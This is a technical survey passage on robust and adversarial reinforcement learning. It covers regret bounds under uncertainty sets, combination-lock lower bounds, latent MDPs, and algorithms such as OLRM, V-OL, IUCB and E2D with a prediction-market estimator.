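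The best rates for a single agent come from *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to the summary in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025), the regret is at most of order d·H·min{H, 1/σ}·√T if the training data cover all the features well. The lower bound has √H in place of the leading H. For H = 100, the two bounds therefore differ by a factor of 10 in the regret, or 100 in the number of episodes.

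In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) replace the linear structure with a general class F of candidate value functions, such as neural networks. They assume that F is *complete*, meaning that a robust Bellman update of any function in F gives another function in F. A second class, G, must approximate the solutions of the dual problems. For total variation, they also assume that nature cannot move the agent to states that training cannot reach.

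The number of states no longer appears in their bounds. Its place is taken by d_BE, the *robust Bellman–Eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the largest number of policies that can be played one after another with each exposing an error in some candidate value function that the earlier ones had not revealed. For total variation, the learner needs about

H⁵·min{H, 1/σ}²·d_BE·log(|F||G|)/ε²

steps of interaction. If we apply this to a problem with S states and no special structure, it exceeds the figure for OPROVI-TV by a factor of H²·min{H, 1/σ}·SA.

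The corresponding results for the other two balls are less secure. With finitely many states, the χ² bound is again polynomial in S, A and H, so the example with the doors contradicts it too. The bound probably fails because d_BE measures errors in the states visited in training, while the guarantee also depends on errors in states where nature could send the agent. The KL bound is proportional to σ², so it falls to zero with σ. This cannot be right, because the problem then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which still takes data to solve.

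Ghosh and colleagues also tested a neural-network version with total variation on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained it with a standard pole and tested it with poles from a quarter to twice that length. Its average reward stayed near the maximum of 500, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. This is encouraging, but the experiment does not test the case that theory identifies as hard, because a CartPole episode ends in a fail-state when the pole falls.

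### Several agents

When there are several agents, each has its own reward, and the next state depends on all of their actions. Zheng and Lin look for a *robust coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint policy, possibly coordinated through shared randomness, from which no agent can improve its own worst-case performance by switching policies alone. Regret is now the amount that some agent could have gained by deviating, summed over episodes.

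Support shift causes the same problem when there are several agents. Zheng and Lin prove a lower bound on regret of order σHT for two agents. If the worst state is worth 0 to every agent and the features satisfy certain other conditions, their algorithm has regret of order d·H·min{H, 1/σ_min}·√T, where σ_min is the smallest of the agents' radii.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) identifies a second difficulty, which remains even without support shift. For long episodes, the lower bound depends on the number of joint actions, which is the product of the agents' individual action counts. Zheng and Lin report that, with simulator access, an algorithm exists whose sample complexity grows only with the sum of those counts. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 9,765,625. Their own regret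 bound does not explicitly contain the number of joint actions, but their features have to describe joint actions. If every combination of state and joint action needs its own feature, the number of features, d, is at least as large as the product.

### Which assumptions can a designer check?

The regret bounds in the next table leave out logarithms and lower-order terms.

| Assumption | Ball | Regret bound | What the designer has to know |
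|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-states | Total variation | √(min{H, 1/σ}·H²SAT) | Whether failure ends the episode with no further reward |
| Bounded C | Total variation | √(C·S³AH⁴T) | How often each policy reaches each state, in training and in its worst case |
| Bounded C | χ² | (1 + √σ)·√(C·S³AH⁴T) | The same |
| Bounded C, positive p_min | KL | (1 + H√S/(σ·p_min))·√(C·SAH²T) | The same, and the probability of the rarest transition |
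| Linear structure, fail-states, good coverage | Total variation | d·H·min{H, 1/σ}·√T | Whether the known weights describe every transition, and whether training covers all the features |

Fail-states are the easiest to check, because they follow from the rules of the task. A designer can see whether a fall ends the delivery or the robot can get up and continue. The more general condition, vanishing minimal value, is harder to verify because it depends on the solution to the robust problem. Completeness is harder still, because it has to hold for every function in the class under unknown transition probabilities.

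Training data alone cannot show that C is small. If a policy has not reached a state in a million episodes, we can be 95% confident only that the probability of reaching it is below about three in a million per episode. Within a KL ball of radius 1, that probability could rise to about 10%. A designer who can read the simulator's code might be able to calculate the probability exactly, but can often also start the simulator in the rare states, which removes the need for a bound on C. In the example with the doors, a few training trips that start in the storeroom would show which exit to take.

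## Does it matter whether the environment is fixed or can keep changing?

In a rectangular set that the agent knows, a single fixed transition rule already produces the worst case, so letting the rule change can't make it worse. Such changes do matter for other kinds of sets, and above all for agents that learn during deployment, because past observations are only useful if something about the environment stays the same.

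Suppose again that one of the parcel robot's two routes is locked all day and the other is clear. The robot makes one attempt a day for 1,000 days. If the same route is always locked, the robot finds out which one on the first day and delivers 999.5 parcels on average. If the building manager locks a route at random each morning, choosing the lobby 70% of the time, the robot can learn to prefer the corridor and deliver about 700. If an opponent who has read the robot's program chooses which route to lock, the robot can toss a coin and deliver 500 on average, and no policy guarantees a higher average.

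### One environment, fixed for good

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that knows only that its environment is one of N candidates. The candidates need not be MDPs, since the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. The agent acts in a single unending run. Rewards are between 0 and 1 and are discounted by γ.

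Their measure is the number of time steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from that point on. Their algorithm, MERL, keeps this number below order

N/(ε²(1−γ)³)

with high probability, ignoring logarithms. It repeats the following steps:

1. Among the remaining candidates, find the two that disagree most about the expected reward of some policy over the next d steps. (The search covers policies that are optimal for a remaining candidate.)
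2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, follow that policy for d steps and compare the reward with both predictions.
3. Otherwise, take one step with the optimal policy for the first candidate on the list.
4. Remove a candidate once its prediction errors add up to more than chance would explain.

The length d is a few times the effective horizon, or about 67 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. When everything may depend on the history, no situation occurs twice, so MERL cannot count transitions and tests predictions of reward instead. Each test is informative because the true expected reward lies between the two predictions, so at least one is off by more than ε/8. When no test is worthwhile, the remaining candidates make nearly the same predictions, and a policy that is optimal for one of them is nearly optimal for the true environment.

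In general, no algorithm can improve on this bound except in the logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues show this using a class with N actions, where a different action is slightly better in each candidate, so ruling out one candidate reveals little about the others. For more structured classes, the bound can be much higher than necessary. For example, if we round each transition probability to a multiple of 0.1, an MDP with 10 states and 2 actions has 92,378 possible next-state distributions for each state and action, which gives about 10⁹⁹ candidates. Yet the number of samples needed to learn an MDP grows at most with the square of the number of states, because each observation is evidence against many candidates at once.

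An infinite class of environments can still have a finite bound if it is compact. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. If a finite number of balls of radius ε covers the class, as it does for every compact class, a version of MERL achieves the same bound with the number of balls in place of N and an accuracy of 2ε. Non-compact classes, such as the class of all computable environments, have no finite bound in general.

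In a simpler example, the corridor always earns 0.5 a day, while the lobby earns nothing until day k and 1 a day from then on, where k can be any whole number. Each of these environments follows a fixed rule, but no finite bound holds for all of them. An agent with a limit of 1,000 bad days could visit the lobby at most 1,000 times before it opened. If the lobby stayed closed for long enough, the agent would have to stop visiting permanently, and the lobby might open the next day. If the lobby is certain to open within a year, there are at most 365 candidate environments and the bound applies.

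An environment that follows a fixed rule can still change over time, and the agent can learn to cope with the changes if the class of environments limits how they can happen.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Wang and Si give an example in which the agent can learn which environment it is in only after making a choice it cannot undo. The agent starts in front of two doors. One leads to a room that earns 1 at every step, the other leads to a room that earns nothing, and neither room has an exit. The two candidate environments differ only in which door leads to which room. Whatever the agent does, in at least one of them it has at least a one-in-two chance of choosing the wrong door, so its expected regret there is at least about T/2 after T steps.

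This agent makes at most one mistake under Lattimore and colleagues' measure, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, regardless of how it got there. Once the agent is in the worthless room, every policy earns nothing, so its own is as good as any other.

Lattimore and colleagues point out that, in some classes of environments, an algorithm that minimized their measure would head straight for a trap, because once inside it could never be suboptimal again. They regard this as a failure of the criterion and note that MERL does not behave this way.

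The regret bounds in the rest of this section avoid the problem by assuming either that the agent can always recover from its mistakes or that the environment resets at the end of each episode, which limits the harm from a mistake to that episode. Neither assumption holds for a robot that can destroy itself on the stairs, unless someone replaces it.

### Learning as a substitute for robust planning

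When mistakes are reversible and the environment stays fixed, learning can make robust planning unnecessary. Planning for a general non-rectangular set is NP-hard, and the best policy may need memory. Wang and Si show that an agent can avoid this planning problem if its score is the long-run average reward per step.

Nature commits to one transition rule P from a set U, which may couple the transition probabilities in any way. Let α_P be the highest average reward available to an agent that knows P. If a learning algorithm's regret relative to α_P grows more slowly than T for every P in U, the algorithm is robust-optimal, and its guarantee is

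min α_P over all P in U.

No policy averages more than α_P under P, so none can guarantee more than the smallest α_P. An algorithm with sublinear regret averages α_P under every P, so it guarantees exactly this minimum.

So in the long run, the agent loses nothing by not knowing the rule. If one of two routes is permanently locked, a robot without memory can guarantee an average of only 0.5 deliveries a day, while a robot that learns can guarantee 1. The learning algorithm doesn't have to solve the robust planning problem and may not even need to know U, although calculating the guarantee in advance still requires a search over U. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar idea for nonconvex s-rectangular sets, where memory also helps, and builds an asymptotically optimal policy from a reinforcement learning method.

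Wang and Si's result depends on nature keeping its choice fixed. If nature could lock a different route each day, the guarantee would fall back to 0.5. To ensure that a suitable algorithm exists, they also assume that every rule in U is *weakly communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. This assumption rules out the two-door example.

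Another limitation is that early losses, however large, do not affect a long-run average. An agent that wastes 1,000 of its first million steps, 10,000 of its first hundred million, and so on still has an optimal average, although its total loss grows without limit. Standard learning algorithms behave much like this because they keep exploring and their regret is of order √T.

Wang and Si therefore construct a policy whose total shortfall from the guarantee stays bounded. It works in stages of 2, 4, 8, … steps. In each stage, the agent follows an optimal policy for the worst-case rule P\* and continually tests whether the observed transitions fit that rule. If the test rejects P\*, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm until the stage ends. A false alarm in stage j costs at most 2^j, but its probability is at most 2^(−ζj), where the designer chooses ζ > 1. The expected total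 cost of false alarms is therefore finite, and the agent falls short of the guarantee by at most

span · 2^ζ/(2^ζ − 1) + 1/(2^(ζ−1) − 1).

Here the span is that of the values under P\* and the policy designed for it. With a span of 20, the limit is 27.7 for ζ = 2 and 20.7 for ζ = 5. A larger ζ makes the test take longer to detect that P\* is false, but the delay grows only in proportion to ζ.

This policy has stricter requirements, since there must be only one worst-case rule and the test must be able to tell it apart from the others. The designer also has to find P\*, which means solving the planning problem that learning had avoided. The bound limits the shortfall at all times only if P\* is the true rule. Under any other rule, the agent eventually earns more than the guarantee, but its shortfall may exceed the bound before the test rejects P\*.

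### A new environment every episode

In a *latent MDP*, each episode takes place in one of M MDPs, drawn at random with fixed probabilities, and the agent isn't told which. The agent doesn't know the MDPs or their probabilities in advance, but they stay the same across episodes, so it can try to learn the policy with the highest average reward. Kwon and coauthors proved in 2021 that even this average-case goal can require on the order of (SA)^M episodes for a fixed M, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and that this holds even if the policy only has to be approximately optimal.

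A small example shows where the exponent comes from. Each day, a robot enters one of three identical-looking buildings, each equally likely. It has to pass two doors, and at each one it presses one of A buttons. Each door has one "right" button, which never changes. If a door stays shut, the day is over. Only building 1 has an office behind the second door, where the robot can deliver its parcel and earn a reward of 1.

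| Building | Door 1, right button | Door 1, wrong button | Door 2, right button | Door 2, wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens | Stays shut | Opens | Stays shut |
| 2 | Opens | Opens | Stays shut | Opens |
| 3 | Stays shut | Opens | Opens | Stays shut |

Any button opens the first door in exactly two of the three buildings, and any button then opens the second door in exactly one of those two. The robot therefore gets through both doors a third of the time whatever it presses, and it can't learn from a door opening whether the button was right. The building where both doors open is building 1 only if both buttons are right, so the robot has to guess both at once, searching through A² combinations.

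The same construction works for M buildings with M − 1 doors and A buttons at each door. There are then A^(M−1) combinations, and the robot can test only one every M days. With ten buildings and ten buttons at each door, there are a billion combinations.

This difficulty disappears if someone tells the robot at the end of each day which building it was in. It can then work on one door at a time, since in building 1 each door opens only for the right button. Kwon and coauthors show that learning this after each episode makes the general problem tractable too. The problem can also become tractable if the MDPs differ enough, and the episodes last long enough, for the agent to work out which MDP it is in. Kwon and coauthors combined this *separation* condition with a good initial estimate of the MDPs, though further assumptions could replace the estimate. In 2024, Fan Chen and coauthors determined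 almost exactly how long the episodes have to be for learning to be efficient. The robot's episodes are too short for this approach, because its day ends at the first shut door.

### When nature can change the transitions

Learning remains manageable if only the rewards change between episodes. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) studies the case where an adversary chooses the rewards and the transition rule is unknown but fixed. It proves a hindsight regret of order HS√(AT), ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms, which matches the best known rate. Because the transition rule is fixed, a policy's chance of reaching a given state is the same in every episode. The agent can therefore combine what it has learned about different states to evaluate policies it has never tried.

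Changing transitions can make this impossible. Tian and colleagues prove it with a "combination lock", which has a fixed code of H bits, x₁, …, x_H. At each step h, the agent is in room 0 or room 1 and presses button 0 or button 1. One room is on the correct path, and nature tosses a coin at every step of every episode to decide which one.

- At the start, the agent enters either room with probability 1/2, so half the time it is already off the path.
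- If the agent is on the path, in a room with label y, one button keeps it there. This is button x_h if y = 0 and the other button if y = 1.
- If the agent presses the wrong button, it leaves the path and cannot return.
- At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if it is on the path and 1/2 − ε if it is not.

An agent that knows the code can use the same policy in every episode. It stays on the path whenever it starts there, so its average reward is 1/2. An agent that gets even one bit wrong always ends up off the path and averages 1/2 − ε.

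The labels don't help the agent find the code. Since nature chooses the correct room by a fresh coin toss at each step, the next label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the agent pressed the right button. The only useful information is the reward at the end. Comparing each button the agent pressed with the label of the room it was in also shows that the agent tests exactly one guess at the whole code in each episode.

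The problem is therefore as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, where one arm pays 1/2 on average and the others pay 1/2 − ε. Finding the good arm takes about 2^H/ε² rounds. If T is larger than 2^H, we can choose ε to be about √(2^H/T), so that T rounds are just too few. The agent then loses ε in a constant fraction of the rounds, or about √(2^H·T) in total. If T is smaller than 2^H, ε can be as large as 1/4, and the agent loses about that much in most rounds. Hindsight regret is therefore at least of order

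min{√(2^H·T), T}.

For H = 30, 2^H is about 1.07 billion, so the agent needs about a billion episodes before its regret can grow more slowly than T. Reducing the average regret to 0.01 takes about 10¹³ episodes, ignoring constants. The agent needs this many even though the lock has only two rooms and two buttons at each step, and unlimited computing power would not reduce the number.

In this proof, nature chooses the transitions by tossing coins, regardless of what the agent does, so the lock is also a latent MDP with 2^H equally likely MDPs. Learning is so slow because the transitions vary in a way that hides the effects of each action, and this does not require an intelligent opponent.

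### How much change can an agent cope with?

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) gives an algorithm whose regret rises gradually with the amount of change. Its regret is of order √T + C_P, where C_P measures how adversarial the transitions are over all the episodes. This works well if changes are small or rare. But if even one step is fully adversarial in every episode, C_P can grow in proportion to T, and the bound is then too weak to be useful.

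Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes, T, even if an adversary chooses every transition rule. Their regret is measured against the best policy that can use the whole history of the episode. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, report this rate as √((SA)^H·T), with a matching lower bound. They also prove that the best rate is √(A^H·S·T) if the benchmark includes only policies that depend on the current state and step. With ten steps (H), ten states (S) and two actions (A), the rate falls below T after about 10¹³ episodes for the stronger benchmark and about 10⁴ for the weaker one.

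Schlisselberg and colleagues also attribute the exponential regret to the agent seeing only what happens along its own path. If the agent learned each episode's whole transition rule after the episode ended, its regret against the weaker benchmark would be at most of order √(H³S²AT), even if it still saw only the rewards it received. In the combination lock, for example, the agent could read the code from the transition rule.

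In many systems, only a few steps are open to attack. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. They assume that an adversary can choose the transitions at Λ of the H steps, while the rest follow a fixed but unknown rule. This is difficult to handle because an adversarial step changes how often a policy reaches each later state. Their method splits this frequency into two parts. One is how often the policy would reach the state given a particular outcome of the adversarial steps, which is the same in every episode. The other is how likely that outcome is in the current episode, which the algorithm can treat like a changing reward. The number of outcomes grows exponentially with Λ, but not with H.

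If the adversarial steps are consecutive, regret against the weaker benchmark is at most of order

H√(S³A^(Λ+1)·T) + H²S√(AT),

apart from a term that does not grow with T. For ten states and two actions, the next table gives the number of episodes after which the bounds imply an average regret of about 1 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Steps per episode | 2 adversarial steps | All steps adversarial |
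|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 60 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Doubling the episode length raises the first figure about thirteenfold and the second a billionfold. The first figure is still large, and this method needs a lot of computation.

The algorithm also requires the agent to know which steps are adversarial. An agent that doesn't know can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of adversarial steps and learn which copy does best. If 2 of 30 steps are adversarial, it needs 435 copies. This adds a term of order T^(2/3) to the regret, and Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this rate is the best possible.

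### Why theorists turned to the maximin benchmark

Hindsight regret can be large even when there is nothing to learn, unlike in the combination lock, where knowing the code would help. In an example from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), an opponent tosses a fair coin at each of H steps, and the agent earns 1 if it guesses the last toss. Every agent is right half the time on average. But after T episodes, with T below 2^(H−2), most episodes have a sequence of first H − 1 tosses that occurs in no other episode. A policy chosen in hindsight can recognize each of these episodes by that sequence and guess its last toss correctly, so it is right at least three quarters of the time overall. The agent's regret is therefore at least T/4, although no agent could have done better without hindsight. For H = 30, this bound holds for about 268 million episodes.

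Schlisselberg and colleagues say that such hardness results led researchers to compare the agent with the maximin value of the game instead. In the coin-guessing game, this value is 1/2, so an agent that guesses at random has no regret. In the combination lock, if nature may change the code as well as the labels, no policy can guarantee noticeably more than 1/2 − ε. Every agent earns at least that much on average, so even an agent that never learns has almost no maximin regret. Tian and colleagues prove that, in every game of the type they study, maximin regret can grow more slowly than T, without a factor exponential in H.

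The drawback is that the agent gets no credit for finding a code that really is fixed. A designer who wants the agent to look for a fixed code can give it a class of set-valued models, as described earlier, with one model for each code. In each model, the code never changes but the labels are left open. The true model now guarantees 1/2, because a policy that knows the code averages this much however nature labels the rooms. To have low maximin regret against every model in the class, the agent has to find the code, and the lower bound of √(2^H·T) applies again. Whether the maximin benchmark makes learning feasible therefore depends on which regularities the designer asks the agent to find.

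## Can an agent learn the constraints on an environment that may act against it?

When an agent learns during deployment, nature chooses its data. Nature can give high rewards for a thousand rounds on an arm with a poor guarantee, which leaves the agent with no evidence of how low the rewards could go. Fortunately, the agent doesn't need this evidence, because maximin regret rises only when rewards fall below the best available guarantee, and a large shortfall shows up in the agent's observations. Kosoy and Pathak make this point about bandits, where the learner can ignore any directions in which the adversary never moves. The difficulty is noticing a shortfall soon enough and keeping earlier good results from masking it.

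### Telling adversarial actions from ordinary ones

*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) was an early attempt at this problem. The learner knows an uncertainty set for each state-action pair. In some pairs, an adversary can choose a new distribution from the set at each visit. In the others, the distribution is fixed but unknown. The learner doesn't know which pairs are which, and its performance is compared with that of the maximin policy computed with that knowledge.

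An algorithm that treats every pair as ordinary can fail, as one of their examples shows (the numbers here are ours). A safe action earns 0.5 per step. Two risky actions earn 0.6 while nature behaves well, and the learner tries each of them for n steps. Nature then starts sending the first risky action through a state that the second one also uses, and lowers the reward from there to 0.25. After another n steps, the first risky action has averaged 0.425, but the learner estimates its value at 0.5125 because half of its data on the shared state comes from before the reward fell. So it keeps choosing this action over the safe one, and its regret has reached 0.05n.

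Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, first treats every state-action pair as ordinary and plans optimistically. After each transition, it compares the values of the states it has reached from that pair with the values it predicted. If the total shortfall over n visits exceeds about H√(nS), OLRM marks the pair as adversarial and from then on plans for the worst distribution in the pair's uncertainty set. The test is one-sided, so OLRM does not mark a pair whose behaviour is erratic but favourable. Over T episodes, regret is of order S√(H³AT), ignoring logarithms, the same rate that Lim and colleagues give for when every pair is ordinary.

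The learner still has to know the uncertainty sets in advance. Appel and Kosoy consider this setting a very narrow special case of their own problem, because each set is either a single distribution or already known.

### Learning values without learning the game

Tian and colleagues drop this requirement. Their learner plays a game against an opponent whose actions it never sees, so even unlimited data would not reveal the transition rule. Their algorithm, V-OL, doesn't try to estimate it. It keeps an estimated value and a set of action probabilities for each state and step. At each visit to a state, it does the following:

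1. Draw an action from the current probabilities.
2. Move the state's estimated value toward the reward received, plus the estimated value of the next state and a bonus for uncertainty.
3. Adjust the probabilities in favor of actions that have done well, using a standard rule for bandits with adversarial rewards.

Each state thus becomes a small bandit problem, where the payoff of an action includes the estimated value of the state it leads to. V-OL's regret is at most of order

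√(GH⁵SAT) + HT/G + H²S,

where G ≥ 1 controls how much more weight recent visits get than old ones. The second term arises because each past episode contributes to many later estimates, with weights that can add up to slightly more than 1. With G = 1, this overcounting alone makes the bound proportional to T, so the bound is useless. A larger G reduces the overcounting but makes the estimates noisier. The best compromise gives a regret of order

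H²(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)

once T is at least H³SA. This was the first bound for the problem that grows more slowly than T. It doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, so it also covers several opponents acting together.

### Constraints that many arms share

V-OL's bound grows with the number of the agent's own actions, so it is no use for a problem like the traffic lights in the first section, where the lights can have infinitely many settings. The agent has to learn about some settings by trying others. Kosoy showed how to do this for *imprecise bandits* (later renamed robust bandits), where each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm and the unknown constants enter linearly.

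In the toy city, the expected total of beach and cinema trips is the same every day, so the average total over n days is usually within about 1/√n of this constant, whatever nature does. The same reasoning works for other constraints. If every distribution that nature uses for an arm lies in a convex set, so does the average of these distributions, which the agent can estimate from the average outcome.

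Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of hypotheses that the data have not contradicted. It picks the one with the highest maximin value, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out some hypotheses, and removes those from the list. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the chosen hypothesis's maximin value is at least as high as the true one's. If the arm's average reward reaches that value, the agent has no regret. If it falls short, the average outcome violates one of the chosen hypothesis's constraints, which gives the agent evidence against that hypothesis.

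When there are finitely many outcomes, the regret is of order

Z²·(1/sine + 1)·R·√(WT),

ignoring logarithms. Here Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of independent constraints on each arm, and R measures how sensitive the constraints are to the unknown constants. The *sine* measures the angle at which the constraints meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines the average outcome to a straight line. If the line is 0.995 from the center, it contains points of the disc up to 0.1 on either side of its midpoint. If it is 1 from the center, it touches the disc at a single point. An error of 0.005 in the line's position can therefore change the worst case by 0.1, and such a nearly tangent line has a small sine.

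The theory covers equations, such as a fixed expected total, but not general inequalities. Kosoy reports that simple problems where each hypothesis only sets a limit on an arm's expected reward often have poor regret bounds. But if there is a clear enough gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, IUCB's regret grows only logarithmically with T.

### Measuring distance in one direction

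Appel and Kosoy developed a more general theory that applies to any class of set-valued models. They built on work by Foster and coauthors on ordinary models, which assign one distribution to each action. In both theories, an *estimator* turns the data so far into a prediction for every action, and the agent uses these predictions to choose its next action.

To learn anything, the agent has to know when the predictions conflict with a model. For two distributions p and q, Appel and Kosoy use the squared Hellinger distance,

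D²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(p(o)·q(o)), summed over all observations o.

This is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ is then

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over p in Ψ of min over q in Φ of D(p, q).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero if Φ contains all of Ψ. For example, a predicted success probability of 0.8 is at zero distance from a model that allows probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9, because nature could produce this behavior under the model. The distance from the model to the prediction is positive, since the model also allows many distributions that differ from the prediction. Only the first distance matters here, because a vague model can still be true when nature behaves more regularly than the model requires. If the prediction is 0.45, its squared distance to the model is about 0.00125, and it would take many observations to tell that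 the model is wrong.

### How much regret can nature force while revealing little?

A good choice of action should either earn nearly the maximin value or provide information. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well the agent can do this. Appel and Kosoy call their version *fuzzy*.

Suppose the estimator predicts the distribution M̂(a) for each action a, with expected reward f̂(a). The agent picks a probability distribution p over actions. Nature then gives each model M in the class a weight μ(M) of at least 0, with a total weight of at most 1. The coefficient for this estimate is the value of

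min over p of max over μ of Σ μ(M)·(W\*(M) − E_p[f̂(a)]), summed over all M,

where nature's weights have to satisfy

Σ μ(M)·E_p[D²(M̂(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Nature thus looks for models in which the agent could earn much more than it expects to, but which the agent's actions would hardly distinguish from its current estimate. The coefficient of the whole class, dec(ε), is the largest value over all estimates.

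A small example shows how this leads to exploration. Suppose arm 1 always succeeds with probability 0.5. One model allows arm 2 any success probability, and a second guarantees at least 0.6. The current estimate for arm 2 is 0.3. If the agent always plays arm 1, it earns 0.1 less than the second model's maximin value and gets no evidence against that model. Nature can then give that model full weight, so the result is 0.1 for every ε.

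If the agent instead plays arm 2 with probability q, it expects to lose 0.2q, but the average squared distance to the second model is now about 0.047q. Nature can give that model a weight of at most ε²/(0.047q) and gives the rest to the first model. The result is

0.2q + 0.1·ε²/(0.047q).

For ε = 0.01, this is smallest when the agent plays arm 2 about 3.3% of the time, which gives about 0.013 instead of 0.1. For small ε, the result is about 1.3ε.

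The formula differs from the ordinary theory in two further ways. First, it compares the maximin value with the reward the estimator predicts rather than with the worst case under M, because nature may not choose the worst case. Second, it sets no sharp limit on which models count. A model whose squared distance is 2ε² can still get half the weight, so half of the agent's shortfall counts. An earlier algorithm for ordinary models used a sharp limit, but Appel and Kosoy could not make it work for sets because it gave no guarantee against models just beyond the limit.

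### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm, *Estimations to Decisions* (E2D), repeats four steps in each round:

1. Get a prediction for every action from the estimator.
2. Find the distribution over actions that achieves the minimum in the coefficient, considering only the models not yet rejected.
3. Draw an action from this distribution and record the observation.
4. Reject every model whose squared distances from the predictions, averaged over the agent's action probabilities and summed over all rounds, exceed a limit β.

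The estimator's accuracy determines the limit β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total for a true model must stay below β. In ordinary reinforcement learning this guarantee is enough, because predictions close to the true distribution also give roughly the right reward.

With set-valued models, an estimator can be accurate in this sense and still be far too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy give an example where a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm. The arm actually gives 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The estimator's distance to the true model is zero in every round, so measuring accuracy this way would never reveal the problem. If another arm always gives 0.85, an agent that believes these predictions may choose the first arm forever and lose 0.05 per round.

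Nature can exploit an estimator that simply averages past rewards. Suppose an arm pays 0.9 for 5,000 rounds and then 0.7 for the next 5,000. The average falls slowly after the change, and by the end it has overpredicted the reward by a total of about 690. Doubling both periods doubles this total. The estimator must therefore meet a second condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the predicted minus the actual expected rewards must stay below a limit α that grows more slowly than T.

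### An estimator built as a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's *Robust Universal Estimator* (RUE) meets both conditions by simulating a prediction market and using the market's odds as its predictions. The market has one bettor for each model and a *pessimist* that always bets on low rewards. A third kind of bettor, with very little money, prevents division by zero.

Let m be the market's distribution for the chosen action, and q the closest distribution to m that a bettor's model allows. After observation o, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

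√(q(o)/m(o)) + D²(m, q).

If the model allows m, then q = m and the wealth doesn't change. If the market puts an arm's success probability at 0.3 while the model guarantees at least 0.6, the bettor gains 46% when the arm succeeds and loses 20% when it fails. This bet is fair if the market is right, but if the true probability is 0.6, the bettor gains 20% per round on average.

The pessimist's wealth is multiplied by

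1 + c·(predicted reward − actual reward), where c = √(ln 2/T) for all but very small T.

In each round, the market's predictions minimize a weighted sum, in which each bettor's weight is its share of the total wealth. Each model's bettor contributes twice the squared distance from the prediction to its model, and the pessimist contributes c times the predicted reward. Richer bettors therefore have more influence, and a rich pessimist lowers the predicted rewards. Appel and Kosoy prove that, with these predictions, the total wealth stays the same whatever the agent observes.

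No bettor can therefore ever own more than the whole market, which limits both kinds of error. With N models, each model's bettor starts with a share of about 1/(2N), so the logarithm of its wealth can rise by at most ln(2N). If the model is true, this logarithm rises on average by at least the squared distance in each round. The distances therefore cannot add up to much more than ln(2N), and the exact limit is

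β = ln(2N/δ).

For 1,000 models and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5, no matter how many rounds there are.

The pessimist starts with almost half the money, so its wealth can at most double. In the example with the arm that pays 0.8, the models' bettors have no reason to object to a prediction of 0.9. But if T is a million, the pessimist would double its wealth after about 8,300 such rounds, so the market has to lower its prediction before then. In general, the limit on the total overprediction is

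α = √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))),

or about 5.4√T for δ = 0.001.

RUE needs a finite number of models, but a finite class can often approximate an infinite one. With ordinary models, the closest approximation to the true model is usually slightly false. Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by slightly enlarging each set in the finite class, so that at least one of the enlarged models is true. This makes the models less precise and slightly increases the error.

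### The regret bound

The main theorem states that E2D's regret against every model in the class is at most

2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

To see why, take a true model M and split the agent's shortfall in each round into two parts:

(W\*(M) − predicted reward) + (predicted reward − actual expected reward).

The second parts add up to at most α. For the first part, suppose the squared distance to M in a round is k·ε². If k is at most 1, nature could have given M full weight in the coefficient, so the first part is at most dec(ε). If k is larger, nature could have given M a weight of 1/k, so the first part is at most k·dec(ε). The squared distances add up to at most β = Tε², so the values of k add up to at most T, and the first parts add up to at most 2T·dec(ε). The last term, 2Tδ, covers the chance that one of the estimator's two limits fails.

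If dec(ε) is at most ε, a class of 1,000 models and δ = 0.001 give the following bound after a million rounds:

7,600 + 5,400 + 2,000 = 15,000,

or 0.015 per round. This holds for every true model in the class, including the most favorable one.

### Which classes can an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy call a class *learnable* if some algorithm's regret against all of its models is at most of order T^q, for some q below 1. They prove that the coefficient nearly decides this question:

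- If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and an estimator exists whose α and β grow no faster than a power of T below 1, then E2D learns the class.
- If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

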